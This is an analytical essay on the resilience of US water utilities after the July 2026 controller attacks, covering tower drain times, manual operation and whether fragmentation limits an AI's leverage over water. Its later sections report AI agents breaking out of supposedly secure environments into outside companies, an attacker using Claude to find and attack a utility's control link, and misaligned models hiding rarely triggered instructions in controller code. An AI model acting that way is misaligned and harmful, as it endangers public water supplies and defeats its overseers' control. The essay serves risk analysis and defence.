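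The breach showed that utilities can share a weakness without any live connection between them. One supplier kept documents about many customers in one place, so thieves did not have to visit each town to learn how its equipment was arranged. The internet-monitoring firm Censys also found roughly 200 installations of one Micro-Comm product accessible from the internet, which put some customers within an attacker's reach. Kevin Surace, who heads the security company TokenCore, argued in SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* that protecting the utilities is only half the problem when their suppliers' technology is inside hundreds of them. His company sells security products, but the point applies to any supplier that keeps detailed customer records.

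### Federal rules and voluntary advice

Federal law requires larger systems to assess their risks, but that requirement sets no minimum security standards for a PLC. In 2023 EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and water associations challenged the instruction in court, and EPA withdrew it later that year. Phillis and Daly (2024) reported in *Cyberattacks against America's critical water supplies are dire and getting worse* that attacks on water utilities were becoming more frequent and more severe by May 2024.

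The government has since relied mostly on advice. The FBI and its partners published their advisory on Iranian-affiliated attackers on April 7, 2026, more than three months before the attacks in Minnesota. They urged owners to stop exposing PLCs directly to the internet, and an update on July 22 extended the warning to potentially every brand of PLC. Many utilities either did not receive the advice or did not act on it. WaterISAC has about 400 members, less than 1 percent of the number of community water systems.

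After the attacks, the agencies repeated much of the same advice. They told utilities to:

- route remote access through a secure gateway, so that nobody outside can connect directly to a PLC;
- replace default passwords and allow connections only from known computers;
- turn the physical key switch on the PLC to the position that blocks changes to its program;
- keep a clean copy of the program in case they are locked out.

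Most of these steps cost little, but a part-time operator may need the integrator to carry them out. If the integrator holds the only copy of the PLC program, the utility also has to wait for it after an attack, possibly behind dozens of other customers.

The attacks increased support for binding standards and more federal money, according to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026). The American Water Works Association asked Congress for more cybersecurity funding. Its head of federal relations, Kevin Morley, told Axios that upgrades are hard to pay for because utilities depend heavily on rates set by municipalities, and raising those rates is politically difficult (*Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities*, 2026).

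A rule for utilities would have to reach tens of thousands of owners, many of which have no one who could carry it out. A rule for manufacturers and integrators would involve far fewer organizations. It could, for example, require a unique password for connecting to any new PLC and forbid integrators to leave a PLC open to the internet. However, water utilities keep their controllers for a long time, so a rule covering only new equipment would leave existing PLCs and forgotten modems in place for years, and someone would still have to visit the pump houses to find them.

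## Manual operation and stored water as limits on disruption

The July 2026 attackers locked staff out of controllers in several states, but few customers lost water. Water towers kept the pipes full while operators drove to the pumps and ran them by hand. Both protections are temporary, because a tower eventually empties and a crew of two cannot cover every site day and night.

### What stops and what keeps running

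The first effects depend on which part of the control system fails. If a pump house loses only its link to the control center, a PLC with its own level sensor keeps starting and stopping the pump as before. But many wells are some distance from the tower they fill, and the well's PLC receives the tower's level over a radio or cellular link. When that link fails, the PLC may be programmed to stop the pump, leave it as it was or run it on a timer. The tower drains if the pump stops, and the site can flood if the pump stays on. *Small Texas town foiled Russian hacker group that attacked its water systems* (Miller, 2024) reports that a hack in January 2024 made a town's water system overflow.

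If the PLC itself fails, its outputs usually switch off and the pumps stop. A chemical feeder with a separate power supply may keep running at its last speed, so the dose changes when the flow does. A feeder that adds 1 mg/L of chlorine at 200 gallons a minute adds 2 mg/L if the flow drops to 100.

For a town of 2,000 people with one tower, the order of events would be roughly as follows if nobody stepped in:

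| Time after control fails | What happens |
|---|---|
| First half hour | The pits at stopped lift stations fill, and sewage backs up into the pipes |
| About 2 hours | At a river plant, water with the wrong coagulant dose reaches the filters |
| About 4 hours | Sewage overflows at a lift station with four hours of storage |
| 14 to 22 hours | The tower falls to its fire reserve |
| About 7 hours later | The tower is empty |

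### How long a tower lasts

The drain time of a tank is its usable volume divided by net demand:

*T* = *V*/(*D* − *S*)

Here *V* is the usable volume, *D* is the rate at which customers draw water, and *S* is the rate at which any working pumps still supply it. If *S* is at least as large as *D*, the tank does not drain.

A tank's usable volume is smaller than its total volume. West Virginia University explains that customers cannot use the water at the bottom of a tall standpipe because the pressure becomes too low. Some plants also need a fixed volume in the tank to give chlorine time to work.

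Suppose the 2,000 people use 100 gallons each per day, or 200,000 gallons altogether. Their tower holds 300,000 gallons. The pump starts when the level falls to 180,000 gallons and stops at 240,000, and the town keeps the last 60,000 for firefighting and pressure. A failure just after the tower fills leaves 180,000 usable gallons, enough for almost 22 hours. A failure just before the pump should start leaves 120,000:

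| Situation | Net demand | Time until only the reserve is left |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use, no pump running | 200,000 gallons a day | 14.4 hours |
| Residents cut their use by a quarter | 150,000 gallons a day | 19.2 hours |
| The same cut, and staff run a small second well by hand at 50 gallons a minute | 78,000 gallons a day | 36.9 hours |
| Normal use, and firefighters draw 1,000 gallons a minute | 1,139 gallons a minute | 1.8 hours |

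A request to save water therefore adds about five hours, and a modest backup well adds much more. A large fire uses up most of the margin before an integrator could arrive.

State rules often require about a day of storage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Elevated Storage* requires a volume equal to average daily use or one set by an engineering study. The State of Connecticut's *Potable Water Storage Facilities* sets a similar minimum for systems without fire protection, but allows less if the sources and treatment plant have enough capacity and standby power. The example tower holds a day and a half of average use but may last only 14 hours.

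### Sewage leaves less time

A lift station has the opposite problem, since sewage keeps arriving after the pump stops. Its fill time is the free volume divided by the inflow. In a worked example from the City of Seattle, a station with an average inflow of 1,675 gallons a minute has a working volume of 667 cubic feet, or about 5,000 gallons, which fills in three minutes.

The sewer upstream provides most of the remaining time. In Seattle's example, 4,800 feet of sewer lies between the station and the point where sewage would overflow. If that pipe were 3 feet wide and empty, it would hold about 254,000 gallons, or two and a half hours of average flow. It would hold less with sewage already in it. DHI's *Pump Emergency Storage Estimation*, part of a manual for sewer-modeling software, says new stations should usually have at least four hours between the alarm and an overflow in dry weather.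 Rain that tripled the inflow would cut four hours to 80 minutes.

Rules for lift stations mostly address power failures and broken pumps. Under an Oklahoma rule reproduced by Justia, a city can install a generator that starts automatically, provide 24 hours of storage with an alarm, or combine four hours of storage with a portable pump and a telemetry link to the office and the responsible employee's home. None of these options fully protects against a cyberattack. A generator cannot start a pump whose controller no longer signals it to run, and an intruder may disable the telemetry link first.

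Even when the alarm works, the crew's response uses up part of the storage time. North Carolina DEQ, the state's environmental regulator, requires applicants to estimate how long it takes to answer an after-hours call, drive to the shop, prepare equipment, reach the site and replace a failed pump. If this takes three hours, a station with four hours of storage has one hour to spare. The Illinois Administrative Code advises considering, as a last resort, a controlled overflow from the pit, which keeps sewage out of basements by releasing it somewhere less harmful.

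Losing many lift stations at once does not always cause many spills. After Hurricane Katrina crossed South Florida in August 2005, more than 60 percent of Miramar's 100-plus lift stations had no power, but the city had only a few minor spills. However, people without power may use less water, so a cyberattack on a normal weekday could be harder to handle.

### Braham and Plymouth

On the morning of July 27, Braham's operator found that the water tower needed filling but the well pump would not run. Mayor Nate George said the well had power but no controls, according to MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026). The city asked residents to limit their water use while the tower supplied them.

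Staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, according to George's statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026) reports that the tower usually holds enough water for two days, and 90 minutes of average use would take about 3 percent of that. The tower was already due for refilling when the operator found the fault, so the reserve was probably smaller, but still much larger than the town needed before the plant restarted.

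*Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) credits only the tower with saving the town in its headline. The backup deserves as much credit, because without a clean copy of the program, staff would have had to run the pump by hand until somebody could write or find one. McLaughlin reports that workers did take manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours, possibly before the program was working again.

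The extra work lasted much longer than the outage. A week later the plant was still off the internet, and the two public works employees could adjust its water treatment only from inside the building, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

Plymouth, a Minneapolis suburb of about 80,000, had more sites to look after. At about 12:30 a.m. on July 27, 14 sewage lift stations went offline and two water towers stopped sending pressure readings, according to CCX Media's *One Week Later* (2026). Crews disconnected the control systems from outside networks, then checked and ran the equipment on site. Public works director Michael Thompson said sewage could have entered basements if the city had not found the problem quickly.

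City of Plymouth's *Communications restored at Plymouth water facilities* (2026) reports that crews reconnected all the equipment on Tuesday afternoon, about a day and a half after the failure. Water levels and quality did not change. The city attributes the failure to equipment that used cellular links, so some pumps may have kept running on local controls. The incident is therefore good evidence that a city can cope without its remote link for a day or two, but weaker evidence that it could run 14 stopped lift stations by hand.

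### The hours of work

Plymouth had 16 affected sites. If staff visit each one twice a day for 30 minutes, the visits take 16 staff hours a day (16 × 2 × 0.5), before travel. Fifteen minutes of driving per visit adds 8 hours, bringing the total to 24, or three people working eight-hour shifts. Over a week that comes to 168 hours, which is the work of more than four full-time employees.

Two visits a day are enough only if a lift station's float switch still works, so that the pumps can start and stop automatically. Without it, a person has to pump the pit down, switch the pump off before it runs dry, and come back before the sewage rises again. With four hours of storage, each station needs about six visits a day. Fourteen such stations would take 42 staff hours a day, not counting travel, and heavy rain would increase that.

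Small towns have fewer sites to run but far fewer spare staff. If two people split every hour of the week, each is working or on call for 84 hours. They could probably keep a simple well system going for weeks, as long as neither fell ill and no main broke. A plant that treats river water and needs an operator present around the clock would take 168 hours a week, or at least five full-time employees after allowing for leave.

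That matters most at plants that cut their staff when they automated. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), a design guide from ten states and Ontario, calls for full-time operators at packaged plants that treat surface water unless the regulator has approved an automation plan. A utility with such a plan may no longer employ enough people to run the plant manually.

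Earlier incidents support the claim that trained crews can manage for hours or days, but they don't show whether crews could manage for a month. Security Affairs' *Arkansas City water treatment facility switched to manual operations following a cyberattack* describes a plant that changed to manual control, with no effect on customers expected. A self-published account on longform.social says staff in Minot, North Dakota, ran a regional plant by hand for 16 hours. Maple Plain, Minnesota, ended its local emergency after two days (City of Maple Plain, 2026).

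Utilities short of staff normally borrow people and portable pumps from their neighbors, but in July the neighbors needed them too. Security Today's *Minnesota Water Facilities Shift to Manual Operations Following Cyberattacks* (2026) names five cities that switched to manual operation at about the same time. An integrator shared by several utilities may also be busy, and a town that waited three days for one would empty a tower that holds a two-day supply unless staff could fill it by hand.

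### Processes that are hard to run by hand

To run a simple well by hand, a person switches on a pump, checks the chlorine and switches the pump off when the tower is full. Other equipment requires too many actions or measurements to be run this way.

Membrane filters push water through pores fine enough to stop microbes, and they clog quickly. Suppose a plant has four banks of membranes and each needs a wash every 30 minutes, for a total of 192 washes a day. If every wash means opening and closing six valves, staff working by hand would have to make 2,304 valve movements a day in the right order, and a mistake could damage the membranes or let dirty water past them. Even if the valves have hand controls, it may be safer to stop the plant and supply customers from the water tower.

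Ultraviolet disinfection is also difficult to run manually, because the dose depends on the flow, the condition of the lamps and how much light the water absorbs, and an operator cannot judge it by eye. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board calls for units that stop the flow or sound an alarm when treatment falls short, and that close their valves when they lose power. Stopping the flow protects customers from untreated water but also halts production.

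A wastewater plant is harder to stop, because sewage keeps coming. In basic treatment, an operator can leave the blowers on and accept a larger electricity bill. Removing nitrogen requires air in some tanks but not others, or at some times but not others. Some plants treat sewage in batches, with each tank filling, aerating, settling and draining several times a day. An operator doing this by hand would have to time every stage at every tank, day and night, and keep testing for ammonia and nitrate. Run this way, the plant could probably still remove solids and much of the organic waste while releasing more nitrogen into the river.

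### Losing the switches and the skills

A plant can lose its ability to run by hand without anyone deciding to give it up. When a utility replaces an old panel, for example, it may swap Hand switches wired directly to the motors for a touchscreen that works through the PLC.

Regulators try to keep manual operation possible. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board requires manual control of all equipment at automated surface water plants, a visit by a certified operator at least once a day, and a trial of six months or more with an operator on duty. The Wisconsin Administrative Code likewise requires manual override of every operation. These rules preserve the manual controls, but operators also need to know how to use them, including how long a pump takes to fill the tower, which valve to open first, and what normal pressure looks like on a gauge. People who ran the pump every day learned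 this on the job, but an operator who has only watched it on a screen may never have had to.

There is little direct evidence on how fast water operators lose such knowledge. Facilities in the SANS survey that had tested manual operation did so without their usual screens, but such a test can still leave the PLC running. In a harder drill, the utility would switch off the PLC at a quiet time, with the integrator on hand, and have the night crew run the site for a full shift. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to practice manual operation and routinely test their backups. They also tell staff to check a backup for malicious changes before restoring it, which takes time and requires someone who can read the program.

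Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wants part of a proposed $3 billion in federal cybersecurity grants to pay for manual controls, physical safety devices and regular exercises, according to ASIS International. A hardwired switch is much cheaper than a new control system, but someone who has used it before must be nearby to operate it.

### Physical limits on a wrong dose

An intruder who can change a chemical setpoint cannot make a feeder exceed its capacity. Suppose the example town's chlorine feeder normally runs at a fifth of full speed and adds 1 mg/L. An intruder could raise the dose to at most 5 mg/L by running it at full speed. A spare feeder can raise that limit. Minnesota Administrative Rules' *Chemical Addition* requires at least two feeders where treatment is necessary to protect the supply, so that one can replace the other. If the same PLC could run both at full speed,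 the dose could reach 10 mg/L.

The size of the chemical tank limits how long an overdose can last. If the town's tank holds a day's supply, enough to treat 200,000 gallons at 1 mg/L, it can treat only 40,000 gallons at 5 mg/L. A well pump delivering 300 gallons a minute would use it up in a little over two hours. After that the feeder would add nothing, and the town would receive untreated water, which is more dangerous than the overdose. A plant that feeds directly from a bulk tank holding a month's supply lacks this protection.

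Water already in the tower dilutes the overdose. If the 40,000 gallons at 5 mg/L mixed with 180,000 gallons in the tower at 1 mg/L, the result would be about 1.7 mg/L. A poorly mixed tower would dilute it less, and customers on the pipe between the well and the tower would get the full 5 mg/L. The margin between the normal and maximum feed rates matters more for a caustic chemical that adjusts pH than for chlorine, because a large enough feeder could add enough of the caustic chemical to injure people.

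These limits help explain why operators such as Chris Hughes of Cavendish, Vermont, think it might be difficult to poison a town remotely, as McLaughlin reports. Hughes was more concerned that a hacker could burst a pipe by making the pressure fluctuate, which a small feeder and a large tank would not prevent.

Alarms can help operators catch a wrong dose sooner. Wisconsin's alarm rule covers feeder failure and chemical feed above or below the desired range. The alarm needs its own sensor and route to the operator, since an intruder who controls the PLC may be able to silence any alarm that runs through it. At automated surface water plants, the Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board requires a shutdown on every major alarm and forbids an automatic restart afterward. Illinois General Assembly's *Automatic Equipment* also requires a manual restart after an automatic shutdown, but lets some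 enclosed groundwater plants start automatically. An intruder could exploit automatic shutdowns by triggering false alarms, which would stop the plant and leave the town relying on its water tower.

Routine sampling is slower but harder to tamper with remotely, because a person collects and tests the water. It is best at catching errors that last. An operator who checks a village's chlorine once a day could miss a two-hour overdose, but would probably find the chemical tank empty the next morning.

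Once staff find unsafe water, they need another source of safe water. NHMRC's *Short-term evaluation of operational monitoring*, part of Australia's drinking water guidelines, lists possible responses such as shutting down the plant, switching to another supply, holding unsafe water in the pipes for disposal and flushing the mains. A town with two tanks can isolate the one holding unsafe water and supply customers from the other. If a town has only one tower and the unsafe water is already in it, staff may have to drain the reserve that would have supplied customers during the shutdown.

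## Whether low automation and fragmentation limit an AI's leverage

Tank and feeder sizes limit the harm at a single plant. A broader argument holds that the American water sector as a whole would give little leverage to an AI system, or to people using one. It has four premises:

1. Much of the equipment does not obey software. No program can turn a hand valve.
2. Each site needs separate work, because every utility has its own pumps, wiring, passwords and managers.
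3. People can take over and run the equipment by hand.
4. One town's failure does not spread, because most systems share no pipes.

If all four claims are true, an AI could cause trouble in some towns but could not change, withhold or threaten water service on a larger scale. Each claim is true of many utilities, but there is also a good counterargument to each.

### Replies to the four premises

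The lack of software-controlled equipment mainly protects small communities. Most utilities probably have no SCADA, but those that do serve at least two-thirds of customers.

AI is reducing the work attackers must do at each site. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that attackers once might have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before targeting it. In Alspach (2026), *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security says code that works against only one organization used to be a poor investment, but becomes worthwhile if it costs "$3 and three minutes" (a figure of speech, not a measurement) with a language model.

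The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan the steps to a set objective. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three models succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts. Three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded in 18 to 32 percent, and the best American model that anyone can download succeeded in 5 percent. The test covered only planning, and carrying out a plan at a real plant is harder. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, concludes that attackers still need to understand the process and engineering of each site, but that AI reduces the effort.

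AI can also save defenders effort. Wieczorek gives the example of a control system with only 12 copies in the world, too few for a security company to build a product around. AI agents could now make custom protection for it.

A utility can operate manually only as long as its stored water lasts and its crew can keep working. Manual operation also works less well when many towns need help on the same day.

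A shared weakness can cause failures in many towns even if their pipes are separate, as the July 2026 attacks suggested. AI could add new shared weaknesses. Thapa and colleagues warn that one compromised model, software library or update channel could affect every organization that relies on it. They acknowledge that evidence on how AI failures spread between systems is sparse. Only 23 of the sources they reviewed dealt with this, compared with 157 on new attack and defense capabilities.

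### Leverage as a sum

A simple formula shows how these arguments fit together. For each utility, multiply four numbers, then add up the results:

*L* = sum over all utilities of *N* × *p* × *a* × *T*

Here *N* is the number of people served, *p* is the chance that the AI or the attacker reaches the utility, *a* is the share of its functions that respond to commands, and *T* is the number of days until staff recover control. The result is in person-days of affected service. A town of 5,000 with a 2 percent chance of being reached, 10 percent of its functions responding to commands and a one-day recovery adds 5,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 1 = 10 person-days. A city of 1 million with the same chance of being reached, 80 percent of its functions responding to commands and a three-day recovery adds 48,000 person-days.

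If *p*, *a* and *T* are the same everywhere, the sum is their product times the total population, so the number of utilities makes no difference. Fragmentation reduces average leverage only if it makes people harder to reach or quicker to recover.

The formula is crude. It treats a million people affected for one day as equal to a thousand people affected for a thousand days, although the first would give an attacker far more national attention. It also gives an average, which hides the difference between scattered failures and the same number happening at once.

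### Two invented sectors

Suppose two sectors each serve 10 million people. The first has 2,000 mostly manual utilities, each serving a town of 5,000 people, where 10 percent of functions can be controlled by commands and staff recover in a day. The second has ten automated utilities, each serving 1 million people, where 80 percent of functions can be controlled by commands and recovery takes three days.

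A hypothetical attacker has 1,000 hours. Reaching a town takes 20 hours, and reaching a large utility takes 500 because it has security staff. The attacker can reach either 50 towns (2.5 percent of all the towns) or two large utilities (20 percent of all the large utilities). The table gives the leverage in person-days under these assumptions and then under different ones.

| Assumptions | 2,000 manual towns | 10 automated utilities |
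|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 25,000 | 4.8 million |
| AI cuts the work per site by 90 percent | 250,000 | 24 million |
| One method reaches every site | 1 million | 24 million |
| 80 percent of functions obey commands | 200,000 | 4.8 million |
| Recovery takes three days | 75,000 | 4.8 million |
| The last three changes together | 24 million | 24 million |

The towns' total depends most on how widely a method is assumed to work. A method that works everywhere multiplies the total by 40, while full automation multiplies it by 8 and slower recovery by 3. With all three changes, the two sectors' totals are equal, although one sector still has 200 times as many utilities.

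However, low automation is a stronger protection than fragmentation. Even when one method works in every town, the total is only 1 million, well below the starting value for the automated sector. An attacker can overcome fragmentation remotely by finding a shared weakness, but someone has to visit a town to replace a hand valve with a motorized one.

Better security at the large utilities would make the starting totals match only if it raised the time needed to reach one of them to 96,000 hours, or about 46 years of full-time work for one person.

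These totals count loss of control, which customers may not notice until the stored water runs out. If every utility has one day of storage, the starting total falls to zero for the towns and to 3.2 million for the automated utilities.

Storage helps less when towns have to wait for recovery crews. Suppose AI lets the attacker reach 500 towns at once, and the available integrators can restore 50 a day. The average recovery time rises from 1 day to 5.5, and the total rises from 250,000 person-days to almost 1.4 million. A day of storage would remove less than a fifth of that total.

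The United States resembles both invented sectors. Its tens of thousands of small systems are like the manual towns, and its few hundred largest are closer to the automated utilities. The largest systems account for most of the sum unless they are much better protected than the small ones.

### Granted control, disruption and dependence

Low automation and fragmentation limit granted control more than any other form of leverage. Here *p* is the chance that an owner installs the software and lets it write setpoints. Small plants seldom save enough from the software to justify its cost, and each council or board decides separately.

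These obstacles are weakest at large utilities, which have the equipment and save the most money. Control could therefore spread to many water customers while most utilities still had none. The supplier's sales staff would overcome the fragmentation one contract at a time, and a later software update could reach every utility under contract at once. Utility staff could still switch the equipment to Hand, so *T* would be short wherever they had kept up their skills.

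One exposed controller can be enough to disrupt a utility if it runs an essential function. If a town's only automated function is its only well pump, losing that pump stops the whole supply, so the average share of 10 percent badly understates the danger. A town with no controllers on any network is safe from this kind of attack, but one with a single PLC, a forgotten modem and no one monitoring them may be worse off than a city with full SCADA and a security team.

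The range of Minnesota systems in Bluefield Research's *Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) shows that size alone did not keep utilities safe in July. Low automation helped more with recovery, because operators who occasionally run a pump by hand can do so in an emergency.

For dependence, *p* is instead the chance that a utility adopts the software, *a* is the share of its work that staff can no longer do without it, and *T* is the time it takes to replace the software or relearn the work. The rural water apprenticeship takes 4,000 hours, or about two years. With the other numbers equal, a town that needed two years to replace its lost skills would add as much to the sum as 730 towns that each recovered in a day.

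Low automation prevents dependence on AI software only until a utility adopts it. The small utilities that have not yet adopted it also have the fewest people who could do the work without it. Fragmentation gives them little bargaining power, since a village of 170 people cannot insist that a supplier keep an old product running. But a supplier has leverage only if customers cannot easily replace it, so a town that can hire a contract operator or buy a similar program elsewhere is much less vulnerable.

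The three forms can also reinforce one another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which small disruptions accumulate and weaken a system until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale in water utilities. If reliance on software lengthens a utility's recovery from one day to ten, an ordinary intrusion becomes ten times as damaging, measured by recovery time, even if the attackers are no more capable.

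### Influence through operators and engineers

Software can affect a plant without being connected to it. An operator at a fully manual plant can ask a chatbot how to set the chlorine feeder and turn the dial accordingly. If the chatbot assumes a 6 percent chlorine solution and the drum contains 12 percent, the operator will add twice the intended dose.

Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for AI tools that employees use without approval or any record. They say that staff at essential services may use public chatbots this way for troubleshooting, writing code and making operational decisions. A survey of installed AI systems would miss this use.

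The formula can also include advice. Let *b* be the share of functions on which people seek the software's advice, and *f* the share of that advice they follow. The effective share under the software's influence is then *a* + *f* × *b*. Suppose software can directly operate 10 percent of a town's functions, and operators seek its advice on another 60 percent and follow it 90 percent of the time. The effective share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, not far below the 0.8 of the automated utilities.

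That number applies to ordinary advice, but a sensible operator would probably reject a recommendation to triple the chlorine or leave a pump off while the tower drained. If operators followed only a fifth of harmful recommendations, the effective share would fall to 0.22. They would be most likely to follow harmful advice that was slightly wrong and hard to check, such as a coagulant dose that leaves too little margin before a storm.

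The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes early evidence that reliance on AI encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. That evidence does not come from water plants. Thapa and colleagues give a hypothetical example from an electricity grid. An attacker alters a document that an AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. A tired operator with little time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure.

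An AI could affect more utilities at once through the engineers who program their equipment. An integrator might test an AI-written PLC program at one pump house and then reuse it in 60 towns. If the towns averaged 5,000 people, a mistake in that program could affect 300,000 people. The program would keep running after the integrator closed the AI tool, and disconnecting the PLC from the internet would not remove the mistake. An attacker or a misaligned model could also hide a harmful instruction in the program that took effect only under rare conditions.

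Code written this way is easier to check than a live program that keeps changing its setpoints. An engineer can test it on a bench with failed sensors and a full tank, and it stays the same until someone edits it. The danger is greatest when the reviewer relies on the same AI model to explain what the code does. This concern is based on how integrators reuse their work, not on a known accident at a water utility.

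### Whether variety confines the harm

In Alger (2026), *100+ Internet-Exposed Water Systems Faced Cyberattacks Last Month*, John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo argues that public utilities in countries such as the United States and Britain are distributed and varied, so successful attacks on small or rural ones do not become a broad threat to the public. Gallagher still considers the attacks "warning shots" that call for more money and automated defenses.

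The comparison with Britain is weak for water, because a few regional companies serve most of England. Gallagher's point fits the small American systems better, and the limited effects of the July attacks support it.

Matt Hartman of the security firm Merlin Group instead called the attacks evidence of "a systemic risk, not a series of isolated incidents." He pointed to causes that many attacks share: equipment that was never meant to be on the internet and attackers' interest in the companies that support it. His view is compatible with Gallagher's point that each attack affects few people, because a shared cause can produce hundreds of minor incidents without producing a national emergency.

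Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens assumes that some intruders will get in and wants utilities to divide their networks into small sections, so that an intruder in one cannot reach the next. This would give a large utility some of the separation that small towns have without planning it. All three companies sell security products or services, so these specialists have a reason to stress the danger, though Gallagher's view of small utilities does not help to sell anything.

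In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) worry more about the large and medium-sized systems that serve most Americans. They argue that even these have not adopted the advanced protections common in aviation, finance and nuclear power, and that a broad attack on water could have consequences comparable to a national public health crisis. An attack that severe would have to succeed at many large utilities and continue for longer than those utilities could operate manually, and the July attacks did neither.

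### People using AI and AI acting on its own

In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico, with help from AI. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, including a 17,000-line script, and used OpenAI's GPT models to analyze stolen data.

The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While mapping the office network, Claude identified a server that linked that network to the control systems and recommended the server as a target. Claude then compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the control systems.

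The case supports both sides of the argument. AI gave an attacker who knew little about water systems a plausible route to the controls within hours, but an ordinary password stopped the attempt. Dragos concludes that AI made industrial systems easier for intruders to find but did not provide new ways to attack them. The federal warning issued later in 2026 about AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers shows that other attackers are preparing tools aimed directly at PLCs.

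The evidence on AI acting on its own comes from outside the water sector. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, found that fully autonomous attacks were still limited because AI systems could not reliably complete long sequences of steps without people, according to TechInformed. Part of that report is now out of date. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in mid-2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure.

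An AI that broke into a company would still be far from having leverage over water. To threaten a region, it would need to keep its access at many utilities at once, and using that access at one would warn the others. Operators could then unplug modems and switch pumps to Hand. An AI acting alone would also have no crew to send to a site where the controls did not respond.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It lists three features of an AI's surroundings that affect the risk: how critical the system is, what channels the AI has for acting on it, and what actions the AI is permitted to take. These roughly match *N*, *p* and *a* in the formula. The list omits recovery time, but the report separately recommends strengthening critical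 infrastructure so that society can absorb shocks.

### Gradual dependence on AI

An AI could also gain influence without attacking anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes people passively giving up control from AI systems actively undermining it. According to the paper, the evidence on active undermining concerns particular capabilities and does not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

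*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the passive route. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. Workers can strike or refuse an order, and a state that depends on its citizens has to keep them reasonably healthy and willing. If AI replaces that work, people lose this influence even if no AI system seeks power. Competition then makes the change hard to stop, because organizations that keep people in charge fall behind those that do not.

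Kulveit and colleagues write about the economy, culture and the state, so their argument needs some adjustment to fit water utilities. A water operator is a small example of the safeguard they describe, since a town that cannot run its plant without the operator has someone who can refuse a dangerous instruction. But a water utility is usually a local monopoly, so a town that keeps its operators does not lose customers to an automated neighbor, and the pressure to automate comes from tight budgets and unfilled jobs.

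Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. This could cause a shortage of water operators well before the software is ready, and the shortage would then make automation necessary. For example, a young worker may decide against a two-year apprenticeship, or a council may leave a retiring operator's post empty because a supplier has promised an automated plant.

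Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that slows or reverses the process, and that they underestimate organized opposition and conflict. The water sector gives this objection some support. Customers can vote out a board after a bad failure, and states and water associations forced EPA to withdraw its cybersecurity instruction in 2023. Fragmentation gives people thousands of separate places to refuse AI control, and a town that refuses can be an example to others.

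Fragmentation also makes a gradual change across utilities harder to notice. Each utility might reasonably decide to leave one more job unfilled or accept one more automatic setting, and no council would see how many other utilities had done the same.
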